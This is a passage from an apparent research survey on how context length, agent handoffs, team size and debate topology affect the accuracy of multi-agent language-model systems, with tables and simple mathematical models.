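In 2023, Liu and colleagues described the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models tend to use the beginning and end of a context better than the middle. Zhang and colleagues measured this on newer models by placing a mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of the context. They added other problems, either with worked solutions or without answers. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 problems.

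| Model | About 64,000 tokens, with solutions: end → middle | 8,000 tokens, without answers: end → middle |
| :- | :- | :- |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 92% | 94% → 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 94% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 90% → 64% |
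| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |

When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, three of the four newer models had almost no trouble with a target problem in the middle of the context. All four still did much worse in that position when the surrounding problems had no answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell more than its predecessor's. When the researchers added a copy of the target problem at the end of the 8,000-token context, all nine models scored within 4 points of their usual results.

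The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. A model given many unanswered problems has to work out which one to solve, and repeating the target problem at the end makes that clear. So accuracy probably fell partly because the surrounding problems misled the models, as well as because of position. This suggests repeating an agent's assignment after the team's shared transcript, which adds little text and doesn't withhold any information.

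Researchers disagree about what causes the position effect. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the models' architecture, before any training, and reports that it grew stronger relative to the end position during the first 100 training steps. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to training tasks that reward finding both early and recent information. Even if the architecture causes the bias, different training might overcome it, and the improvement with worked solutions suggests that developers can at least reduce it.

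### Earlier errors and the number of steps

An agent's context gradually fills with its own output, including its mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), errors in a model's history made further errors more likely. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its performance significantly, while prompting it to check its work did not fully solve the problem. The shorter history worked because each step in that task depended only on the current state. It would not work for a bus report, because the writer may need a fact from much earlier.

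Serval tested the effect of an earlier error more directly by changing one count in the model's history to a number 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When it was reminded of the correct count before each later record, it recovered within two steps in all 20. Errors in reasoning can also persist. *Re²* (2026) cut wrong solutions off at 20% to 80% of their length and had models continue from there. The models rarely recovered, and often did much worse than when they started the same problem from scratch.

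*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that accuracy declines because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. Mittal tested nine mostly older models in three formats on tasks such as tracking account balances. In the first format, the model received instructions one at a time and kept the full history. In the second, it received a shortened history and a record of the current state. In the third, it received all the instructions in a single message. Success fell fastest with the shortened history, and at about the same rate in the other two formats.

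This shows that cutting an agent's history can hurt its performance. It is weaker evidence that a long history is harmless, because the cuts also removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which it may have needed. *MM-ContextFold* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search through text and images. Of four methods, the one with the smallest context became markedly less accurate on longer runs, although those runs may have involved harder questions.

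### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

A team can give an agent a short context by starting it from a summary, at the risk of relay loss. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, built a model to weigh that loss against the cost of a longer context. In their model, a task is a chain of $L$ steps and succeeds only if every step does. If an agent with $c$ tokens in its context fails at a step with probability $\varepsilon(c)$, the log-loss of that step is

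$$g(c) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon(c)).$$

Log-losses are convenient because they add over a chain of steps, while success probabilities multiply. A step with a 1% chance of failure has a log-loss of about 0.01. A hundred such steps total about 1, which means a success rate of $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

A single agent keeps its whole history. It starts with a task statement of $c_0$ tokens and adds $k$ tokens at each step, so at step $t$ it has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context. In a chain of fresh agents that do one step each, every agent after the first gets the task statement and a summary of $s$ tokens, so it has only $c_0 + s + k$. Each handoff adds a cost $h$, which is the extra log-loss from relay loss. The chain beats the single agent when

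$$\sum_{t=2}^{L}\bigl[g(c_0+kt)-g(c_0+s+k)\bigr] > (L-1)h.$$

The left side is what the chain gains from shorter contexts, and the right side is what it loses at handoffs. The gain comes from the summaries, not from having more agents. An agent at step $t$ that reads the team's full transcript instead of a summary has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context, the same as the single agent. The handoff then loses nothing, but using a fresh agent doesn't help.

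Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement is 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They chose a handoff cost of 0.02 and the curve $g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c$ as plausible values, without measuring them. The single agent's log-loss at step $t$ is then

$$0.002 + 0.000005\,(1{,}000 + 400t) = 0.007 + 0.002t.$$

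Each later agent in the chain has 1,700 tokens in its context, which gives a log-loss of 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. The single agent's steps become more costly than that from step 12 onwards, but by then the chain has fallen behind and needs time to catch up. The totals over $L$ steps are

$$G_{\text{single}} = 0.001L^2 + 0.008L, \qquad G_{\text{chain}} = 0.009 + 0.0305(L-1),$$

and the difference between them is

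$$G_{\text{single}} - G_{\text{chain}} = (L-1)(0.001L - 0.0215).$$

This is positive when $L$ is above 21.5, so the chain first does better at 22 steps. At 21 steps, the single agent's total is 0.609 and the chain's is 0.619. At 22, they are 0.660 and 0.6495. The table gives the corresponding success rates and adds a chain whose agents do five steps each.

| Steps | Single agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
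| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |

Handing off after every step is wasteful in this example. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, where $\lambda$ is the slope of the curve. The formula gives 4.5 here. If each agent takes five steps, the crossover falls from 22 steps to 8.

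If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, shortening the context doesn't help, so a single agent always does at least as well as a team. In their argument for single agents, Tran and Kiela assume perfect use of the context, which corresponds to this case.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model set to a low level of reasoning. A single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an identifier, so the agent had to find the amount in its history or in a note.

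The single agent failed at 2.7% of steps when its context held under 2,000 tokens and at 70.7% when it held 36,000 to 45,000. To measure the effect of a handoff, the researchers had an agent process 12 transactions and then ran the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. Leaving out fees, the agent failed at 5.2% of steps with the history and 2.0% with the note, even though the note was imperfect. This is close to a direct comparison of full and selective sharing, since the model, the earlier work and the next steps were the same.

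Anchan and Sen used the curve and the handoff cost to predict a crossover at 10 steps. They then compared the predicted success rates with the observed rates on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A ledger counted as a success if every non-fee transaction was right and every note passed on the balance unchanged. They excluded fees because each depends on the running balance, so a single early mistake would make all later fees wrong.

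| Steps | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain scored higher than the single agent at every length, and each prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. The chain also scored higher when only the final balance counted, by 64% to 49% at 20 steps. But the single agent's predictions were an easier test, since the curve came from the same single-agent runs. Anchan and Sen also decided some details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. The chain had two advantages as well: its notes did not count towards the token limit for each step, and it generated about twice as much text as the single agent at 20 steps.

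The experiment didn't test the crossover itself, because all three lengths were beyond the predicted 10 steps (uncertainty range 6 to 27). Runs at 5 steps, where the single agent should do at least as well, would have been more informative than runs at 100, where it was bound to fail. With one model and one task, the experiment can show that the method works in at least one case and that notes can beat a full history, but not how often agents in real teams face such a steep curve.

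The same model had a nearly flat curve on another task. Anchan and Sen gave it arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose, and the share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%. However, the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. At the longest length, 51 replies lacked that line, but 47 of them still gave the correct number. A person would barely notice a problem, but a program looking for the answer line would reject a quarter of all replies at that length. The curve therefore depends on the model, the task and what counts as failure.

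### Longer windows, stronger models and more reasoning

Overload will not disappear just because newer models have longer context windows. A longer window lets an agent read more without making it better at using what it reads. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested search agents based on models such as GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents often gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before the window was full. Hard questions lead to longer searches, which explains some of the decline in accuracy, but these failures were also common on easier questions.

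Stronger models have become much better at finding information. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens on MRCR v2, a test of finding items hidden in long texts, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 73.8%. The programmer Simon Willison said that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*).

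These results are the best evidence for the objection, and they make it unlikely that a current top model would overlook the footnote about mild weather. But Du and colleagues showed that a model can recite a passage perfectly and still reason badly with it. None of the controlled experiments above included GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether a fuller context harms its reasoning more than its retrieval.

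There is also evidence that more reasoning helps. Serval notes that turning on a model's thinking mode stopped past errors from causing new ones in the task from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A larger reasoning allowance also corrected the errors in Chu and Shen's lookup test. But irrelevant text can make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens.

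| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

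On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at 89.6%. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues inspected, the models briefly dismissed the plays as irrelevant and moved on to the problem. They took almost as long as usual to find a first candidate answer, but spent much less time checking it.

To confirm that the added text caused this, the researchers took one model's nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them. It ended its reasoning 21% of the time without the added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The earlier reasoning was identical, so only the added text could account for the difference. Prompts and further training meant to correct the problem had limited effect.

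If better models make the curve flatter but not flat, Anchan and Sen's model predicts that fresh contexts will still do better, but only on longer tasks. In their ledger example with one-step agents, halving the slope moves the crossover from 22 steps to 42, and a slope one tenth as steep moves it to 202. This fits the finding in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that stronger models gain less from a tidier context. Better summaries would lower the crossover. With the original slope, halving the handoff penalty to 0.01 would bring it down to 12 steps.

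## How team size multiplies what each agent reads

When agents share everything, each new member adds to what all the others read. As the team grows, each agent's context gets longer and its performance can degrade, even if the task stays the same.

Suppose $n$ agents take turns for $R$ rounds, each turn adds a message of $m$ tokens, and every agent rereads the whole transcript before it writes. The first turn involves no reading, the second involves one message, and so on, so the team reads a total of

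$$m\bigl(0+1+\dots+(nR-1)\bigr)=\frac{m\,nR\,(nR-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With three rounds and 300-token messages, four agents take 12 turns and read 66 × 300 = 19,800 tokens. Eight agents take 24 turns and read 276 × 300 = 82,800, so doubling the team slightly more than quadruples the reading. An agent that reads only two neighbours' latest messages reads 600 tokens a turn at any team size. (The last column below ignores the first few turns, when some neighbours have not yet written anything.)

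| Agents | Context at the last turn, full transcript | Total reading, full transcript | Total reading, two neighbours |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 3,300 | 19,800 | 7,200 |
| 8 | 6,900 | 82,800 | 14,400 |
| 16 | 14,100 | 338,400 | 28,800 |
| 100 | 89,700 | 13,455,000 | 180,000 |

The totals determine what the team costs to run. Accuracy depends on how much each agent has in its context at a time, which grows only in proportion to team size. An eight-agent discussion of this kind ends at about 7,000 tokens, well short of the 30,000 tokens of filler that hurt small models in Du and colleagues' experiments. So for a small team that exchanges short messages, full sharing gets expensive before length alone is likely to reduce accuracy much. Length can become a problem sooner if agents also share what they read, because a second searcher on the bus team could add another 60,000 tokens to the writer's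 context.

### Accuracy as a shared transcript grows

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement. One to eight copies of a model, each with its own invented personality, beliefs and expertise, discussed exam questions for three rounds. Every agent read the whole transcript before its turn, and the first agent wrote the final answer. The experiment varied the number of agents but always used full sharing.

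The researchers report that accuracy rises as the first few agents join and then falls, but this pattern was far from universal. The two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, only got worse as agents were added. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also lost accuracy on several subjects. In formal logic, its accuracy fell from 58.8% alone to 25.5% in a team of eight, about what guessing among four options would give. In philosophy, it fell from 94.1% alone to 60.8% with four agents, then recovered to 74.5% with eight.

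The claim about a rise and fall covers only teams that matched or beat the single agent at two or more sizes, so the choice of cases partly explains the rise. Chance could also produce a peak. Even if all eight team sizes were equally good, the highest score would come from a team of two to seven agents three-quarters of the time.

The drop in formal logic is too large to dismiss in this way, but having more to read is only one possible cause. Larger teams also have more chances to introduce an error, and a different mix of personalities.

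To separate the effect of length from that of the number of agents, Li and colleagues added neutral filler so that the total input length was the same at every team size. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra still rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight, which should not have happened if length were the only cause of the decline. The researchers conclude that the cause is "coordination overhead" rather than long contexts.

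That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Each score comes from 17 questions run three times, so the three results are 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The drop from 37 to 33 is four answers, and a single question that teams of four always got right and teams of eight always got wrong would account for three of them. The college physics results give the conclusion some support, since accuracy held at 72.55% from three to six agents and was lower at eight.

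Even a clear fall would not establish the cause. The researchers use "coordination overhead" to mean whatever effect remains when length is equal, and they never varied it directly. The filler also equalised only the amount of text. An eight-agent transcript still has twice as many messages about the question as a four-agent one, and a model can probably ignore neutral filler more easily than a mistaken argument about the problem it is solving. The control is therefore some evidence against length as the sole cause, but not against overload from irrelevant messages.

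Teams can also fail because agents don't check each other's work. In one of the published discussions, three agents had to find every zero of a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 5. One agent evaluated the wrong polynomial at 2, none tested 3 or 4, and the team missed the zero at 4, even though the discussion was short and the correct polynomial was still at the top of it.

The researchers repeated the test in AutoGen, where the agents also read everything but speak in a flexible order. Llama-3.1-70B scored 75% on abstract algebra with four or five agents and 50% with six. Neither score is possible with 17 questions or 51 answers, so some answers are presumably missing, and such a sudden drop calls for caution.

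### Larger groups whose agents read no more

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) increased the number of agents without increasing how much each one read. Each agent saw a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group had to work out which country's flag it was. The agents talked in random pairs, and each remembered at most eight messages. The limit on total exchanges grew in proportion to group size, so each agent had about as many conversations in a large group as in a small one.

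*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's summary from NTT Research, where Tanaka works, reports that the groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents. The average share of agents who named the right country peaked at 16 agents and then declined. As groups grew, they agreed on a wrong country less often but split between the right one and a plausible rival more often. In one example, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 split between France and Peru.

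Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the split to larger groups being more likely to contain clear evidence for both countries. Suppose one piece of evidence in five clearly points to the right country, one in twenty clearly points to the rival, and the rest are ambiguous. In a group of four, there is a 41% chance that nobody has a piece pointing to the right country, so the group may settle on any answer. With 16 agents, that chance is under 3%. But the chance that at least one agent has a piece pointing to the rival rises from 19% with four agents to 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Agents with clear evidence rarely change their minds, so each camp keeps persuading undecided agents.

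This explains why large groups split, but not why their average accuracy falls. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, undecided agents copy both sides equally readily, and the average share of correct agents keeps rising with group size. That share peaks and then falls only when the model also includes a bias in what undecided agents accept and variation between runs in how misleading the evidence is.

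Shaw compares the split to human groups under "information overload". The comparison does not fit the experiment, because an agent in a group of 128 had no more messages in its memory than one in a group of 16. Each message went to one listener, so the agents were already sharing selectively. Limiting what agents read does not by itself stop a team from getting worse as it grows.

### When the task grows with the team

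In many teams, adding agents also adds work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten agents had 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required four facts, most of them held by other agents. Asking for and sending facts cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for missing facts, answered requests and submitted finished work completed about 204 tasks with ten agents and 400 with twenty. The table gives each model's output as a share of the program's.

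| Model | Ten agents | Twenty agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 27.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 6.7% |

The share fell for six of the eight models, although every team except DeepSeek-R1's completed more tasks in total. DeepSeek-R1's results varied so much between runs that its drop is uncertain. The published comparison reports a much steeper decline in Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency", from 99.8% to 73.2%, but the two figures appear to measure different things. The 99.8% is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the 73.2% matches the number of completed tasks divided by 400.

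Doubling the team lengthened what each agent read, because the prompt included every agent's revenue and the public messages. It also spread the same 100 facts over twice as many agents, so each agent had to get more of them from others. The test cannot separate these two effects.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested teams of up to 100 agents on 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. They divided each task's input equally among the agents, and every agent had to submit the answer for the whole input. They ran each task with six team sizes, three models and three ways of sharing information, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The success rate of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100.

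Much of that decline probably comes from the growing input. Each agent's portion stayed the same size, so 100 agents had to handle 50 times as much data in total as two. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent that received all the data also did worse as the data grew, falling from 96.7% to 20.0% on the easiest group of tasks. The researchers report that teams did worse still, but it is unclear by how much, because two-agent teams using this model average about 62% in that comparison and 34.4% in the main results.

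Length was probably not the main problem. The agents' contexts were on average only 2.4% to 7.5% full, depending on the model, which is roughly 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Some models do get worse at such lengths, but the logs point to other causes. In about 300 runs that the researchers classified, they found these failures, some of which occurred together:

- In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had enough data. One had heard from only 28 of 100 agents.
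- In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data but still got the answer wrong, for example by submitting 619 instead of 620.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information but fail to combine it. The third group supports this, but the first shows that agents often failed to gather enough as well. Adding a round in which agents discussed their strategy before exchanging data gave them more to read, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on the hardest tasks from 11.5% to 17.8%.

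### Changing how agents share

SILO-BENCH also directly compared three ways of sharing. Agents could broadcast each message to everyone, address it to a particular agent, or write to shared files that others could open. The table gives success rates averaged over all tasks and team sizes.

| Model | Broadcast | Addressed messages | Shared files |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 31.5% |
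| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

Broadcasting was best for DeepSeek-V3.1 and worst for the other two. The researchers suggest that addressing messages saves an agent from reading irrelevant broadcasts but requires it to decide whom to contact, and that models differ in how well they handle each. GPT-OSS-120B benefited from addressing mainly on the easiest tasks, where one agent can collect everyone's partial results. It scored 34.9% on these with addressed messages and 19.6% with broadcasts. On the hardest tasks, where an agent may need data from all the others, it did slightly better with broadcasts (9.7%) than with addressed messages (7.5%).

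That pattern is weak evidence of overload, because the agents did not read less when they addressed their messages. GPT-OSS-120B's agents sent an average of 2.25 messages in each direction per pair with addressing and 0.78 with broadcasts. The other two models also sent more with addressing. Qwen3-Next-80B's agents averaged only 0.13 messages with broadcasts, so their low score is more likely due to too little communication than to overload. The results are also averaged over team sizes, so they don't show whether broadcasting did relatively worse in larger teams, as it should if overload were the cause. Each combination ran only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

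*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The study changed which agents could communicate and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed results. The table shows how three of the team designs performed relative to a single agent.

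| Task | No communication | Through a coordinator | Everyone with everyone |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Teams whose agents could not communicate did worst on all four tasks, and fully connected teams beat those with a coordinator on three. This is evidence against a simple rule that fewer links are better. It is weaker evidence about how much agents should read, because the designs differed in other ways. The coordinator also divided up and checked the work, and nobody compared the agents' answers in the teams without communication. The coordinated and fully connected teams had similar overheads, 285% and 263% above the single agent, so it isn't clear which design shared less.

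The losses in planning seem to come from dividing a fixed budget among the agents. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the item. Each agent on the team had fewer steps than the single agent, and the team used many of its steps on coordination.

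Across all the tasks, a single agent's performance was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues found that when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to reduce performance. The published version reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of test cases on two sets of software and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. The threshold fits the earlier finding that stronger models gain less from a team, but it does not show whether those models lose less from reading everything.

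In teams of ten agents, Yadav and colleagues removed other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. Seven of the eight models then completed more tasks, though some of the gains were too small to be conclusive. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 15% fewer. The researchers suggest that the revenue figures had encouraged some agents to compete. A shorter context may also have helped, but they removed everything at once, so the two effects can't be separated.

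Some of the same models gained much more when they received the facts they asked for. Hiding information raised o3-mini's output from 50% to 65% of the simple program's. When the environment answered every request automatically, its output rose to 92%. Much of the agents' original shortfall came from teammates who did not send what they were asked for, though automation also saved the agents the work of answering.

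## How seeing other agents' answers spreads errors

Errors like the searcher's mistaken range of 500 kilometres can spread even when agents have little to read. Agents that all believe such an error are no longer independent, so they make the same mistakes and cannot correct them by majority vote.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are right is

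$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2)+5(0.7^4)(0.3)+0.7^5 \approx 0.837.$$

The table shows what happens to the majority vote when some agents copy the first agent's answer.

| Agents that copy the first | How often the majority is right |
| :- | :- |
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 78.4% |
| Two | 70% |
| All four | 70% |

If one agent copies another's answer, the team does no better than three independent agents. If two agents copy that answer, voting no longer helps at all, as in the earlier example where three of five reports came from the same sensor.

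Each agent is still right 70% of the time, so a test of individual accuracy would not reveal the loss. Such a test can also show a gain when the team has not improved. If all five agents read one another's answers and adopt the most common one, each agent's accuracy rises to 83.7%, but a vote on their original answers would have been just as accurate. A fair test of discussion therefore compares the team's final answer with a vote on independent answers.

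### Why sensible agents copy

People can reason well and still copy each other. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) gives an example in which people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag of red and blue ones, then announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel out the fourth person's draw. The next two announcements add only a little more support for red, because both people would have said red after most draws. The fourth person therefore says red, and most later people will probably do the same.

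Listening to the others makes each person more likely to be right, but nobody else learns that the fourth person drew blue marbles. A long run of people can therefore agree on red even if they have drawn more blue marbles than red in total. The remedy is to share more, because the group would lose no information if people announced their draws instead of their conclusions. Chu and Shen's agents similarly did better when they exchanged the specifications of an order instead of their probabilities.

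### Sparse and fully connected debate

Multi-agent debate is a common way for language-model agents to use one another's answers. Each agent first answers a question alone. In later rounds, it reads other agents' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own. The team usually ends with a majority vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and concluded that most researchers let every agent read every other agent's answers by convention, without systematically comparing the alternatives.

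In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) compared debates among six agents in which each agent read the answers of two, three, four or all five of the others. This early study used models that are now old, GPT-3.5 for text questions and GPT-4o for questions about images.

| Answers each agent reads | Algebra | School mathematics | Mathematics with images | Tokens saved |
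| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None (vote on independent answers) | 60.0% | 80.0% | 53.0% | – |
| Two | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% | 33–44% |
| Three | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% | 20–29% |
| Four | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% | 9–15% |
| Five (fully connected) | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% | – |

Every form of debate beat the independent vote, but accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of links between agents. A different sparse design was the most accurate in each test. Each experiment used only 100 questions, and most of the gaps between sparse and full debate were no larger than the variation between runs. Sparse debate's token savings are much clearer than any gain in accuracy.

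Li and colleagues also investigated why fewer links might help. They gave an agent prepared solutions to three school mathematics questions and varied how many it saw and how many were correct. Seeing more solutions helped the agent when most were correct, but made it much less likely to answer correctly when most were wrong.

Suppose an agent adopts the majority view among the answers it reads. If each of the other agents gets an easy question right 70% of the time, the agent is right 78.4% of the time after reading three answers and 83.7% after reading five. On a hard question that each gets right only 30% of the time, those figures fall to 21.6% and 16.3%. Fewer links between agents would therefore help on questions that most agents get wrong and hurt on questions that most get right, so the average effect could easily be close to zero.

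### Choosing whom to read

Like the number of links, the choice of which agents to link may matter little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate questions from five tests. Every agent read two others in each round. Average accuracy after 14 rounds was 76.3% when agents always read the same two neighbours and 76.9% when each agent drew two different teammates at random in every round. More elaborate designs, including one that learned which links to keep, scored between 75.7% and 77.1%.

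This makes random selection a strong baseline that a more complicated method has to beat to be worth using. But no agent read all seven teammates' answers, so the experiment can't show whether sparse debate is better than full debate. Stopping early made a much bigger difference to token use. Random debates that ended after round 3 scored 77.3% and used about 12,400 tokens per question, compared with 57,400 for the full 14 rounds.

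Wang and colleagues also compared the answers at rounds 3 and 14 of the same debates. With GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points on school science questions and 4 points on graduate-level science. Longer transcripts are unlikely to explain the drop, because the average number of tokens per round did not increase. The agents probably persuaded one another to abandon some correct answers. With GPT-4.1, however, the extra rounds raised accuracy on school mathematics from 91.3% to 96%.

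Gou and Liu (2026) tried to direct agents to the teammates most worth reading. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, they scored each possible link on the sender's past reliability and confidence, how much the two agents disagreed, how relevant the sender's role was, and the resources needed to send the message. Each of six GPT-3.5 agents then read messages from its two highest-scoring teammates.

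| System | School mathematics | Logic | Common sense | Tokens per mathematics question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Vote on independent answers | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 |
| Full debate | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Fixed ring of neighbours | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
| Two random teammates | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
| Trust-weighted links | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

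The ring and the random links saved more than two-thirds of the tokens but were 1.5 to 2.5 points less accurate than full debate. Trust-weighted links saved nearly as many tokens and gained about 2 points over full debate. Part of that gain may come from a checker that assessed each agent's reasoning and contributed to the trust scores, and from a final vote that gave trusted agents more weight. Without the trust weights, accuracy on school mathematics fell to 81.5%, slightly below full debate.

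When Gou and Liu stopped compressing the messages in this experiment, token use rose by 82% but accuracy on school mathematics stayed about the same, at 84.5%. The agents therefore seem to have gained from knowing which messages to believe, rather than from having less to read.

A small test by Li and colleagues also suggests that who sends an answer matters. They put one GPT-3.5 agent in a team with five weaker ones to judge which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. Average accuracy was 67% when all five weaker agents could read the stronger agent's answers, and 65.8% when only one could.

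### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Whether reading other answers helps depends on how many agents it corrects and how many it misleads. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right before they read anything, $a$ the chance that reading corrects a wrong agent, and $b$ the chance that it misleads a right one. Average accuracy rises only if

$$(1-p)\,a > p\,b.$$

If 70% of agents start out right, discussion raises accuracy only if wrong agents are more than 2.3 times as likely to switch to the right answer as right agents are to switch to a wrong one. If 90% start out right, the ratio must be more than nine, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

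In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents switched between right and wrong answers to school mathematics questions after reading other agents' answers. In one system, where agents answered alone and then read two others' answers, they went from right to wrong over 15% more often than from wrong to right. The researchers also examined ordinary debates among two to five agents, recording for each pair whether one agent's answer changed after it read the other's. Changes from wrong to right never made up more than 17% of the cases.

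Ma and colleagues present the other 83% or more as communication without a benefit. But that group includes agents that were right and stayed right, whose answers could not have been improved. A debate can therefore be useful even if the share of corrections is low. The same study's accuracy results give a better idea of whether debate helped. The table averages them over tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding.

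| Model | One agent | Vote on five independent answers | Debate among five agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.9% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.8% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.2% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

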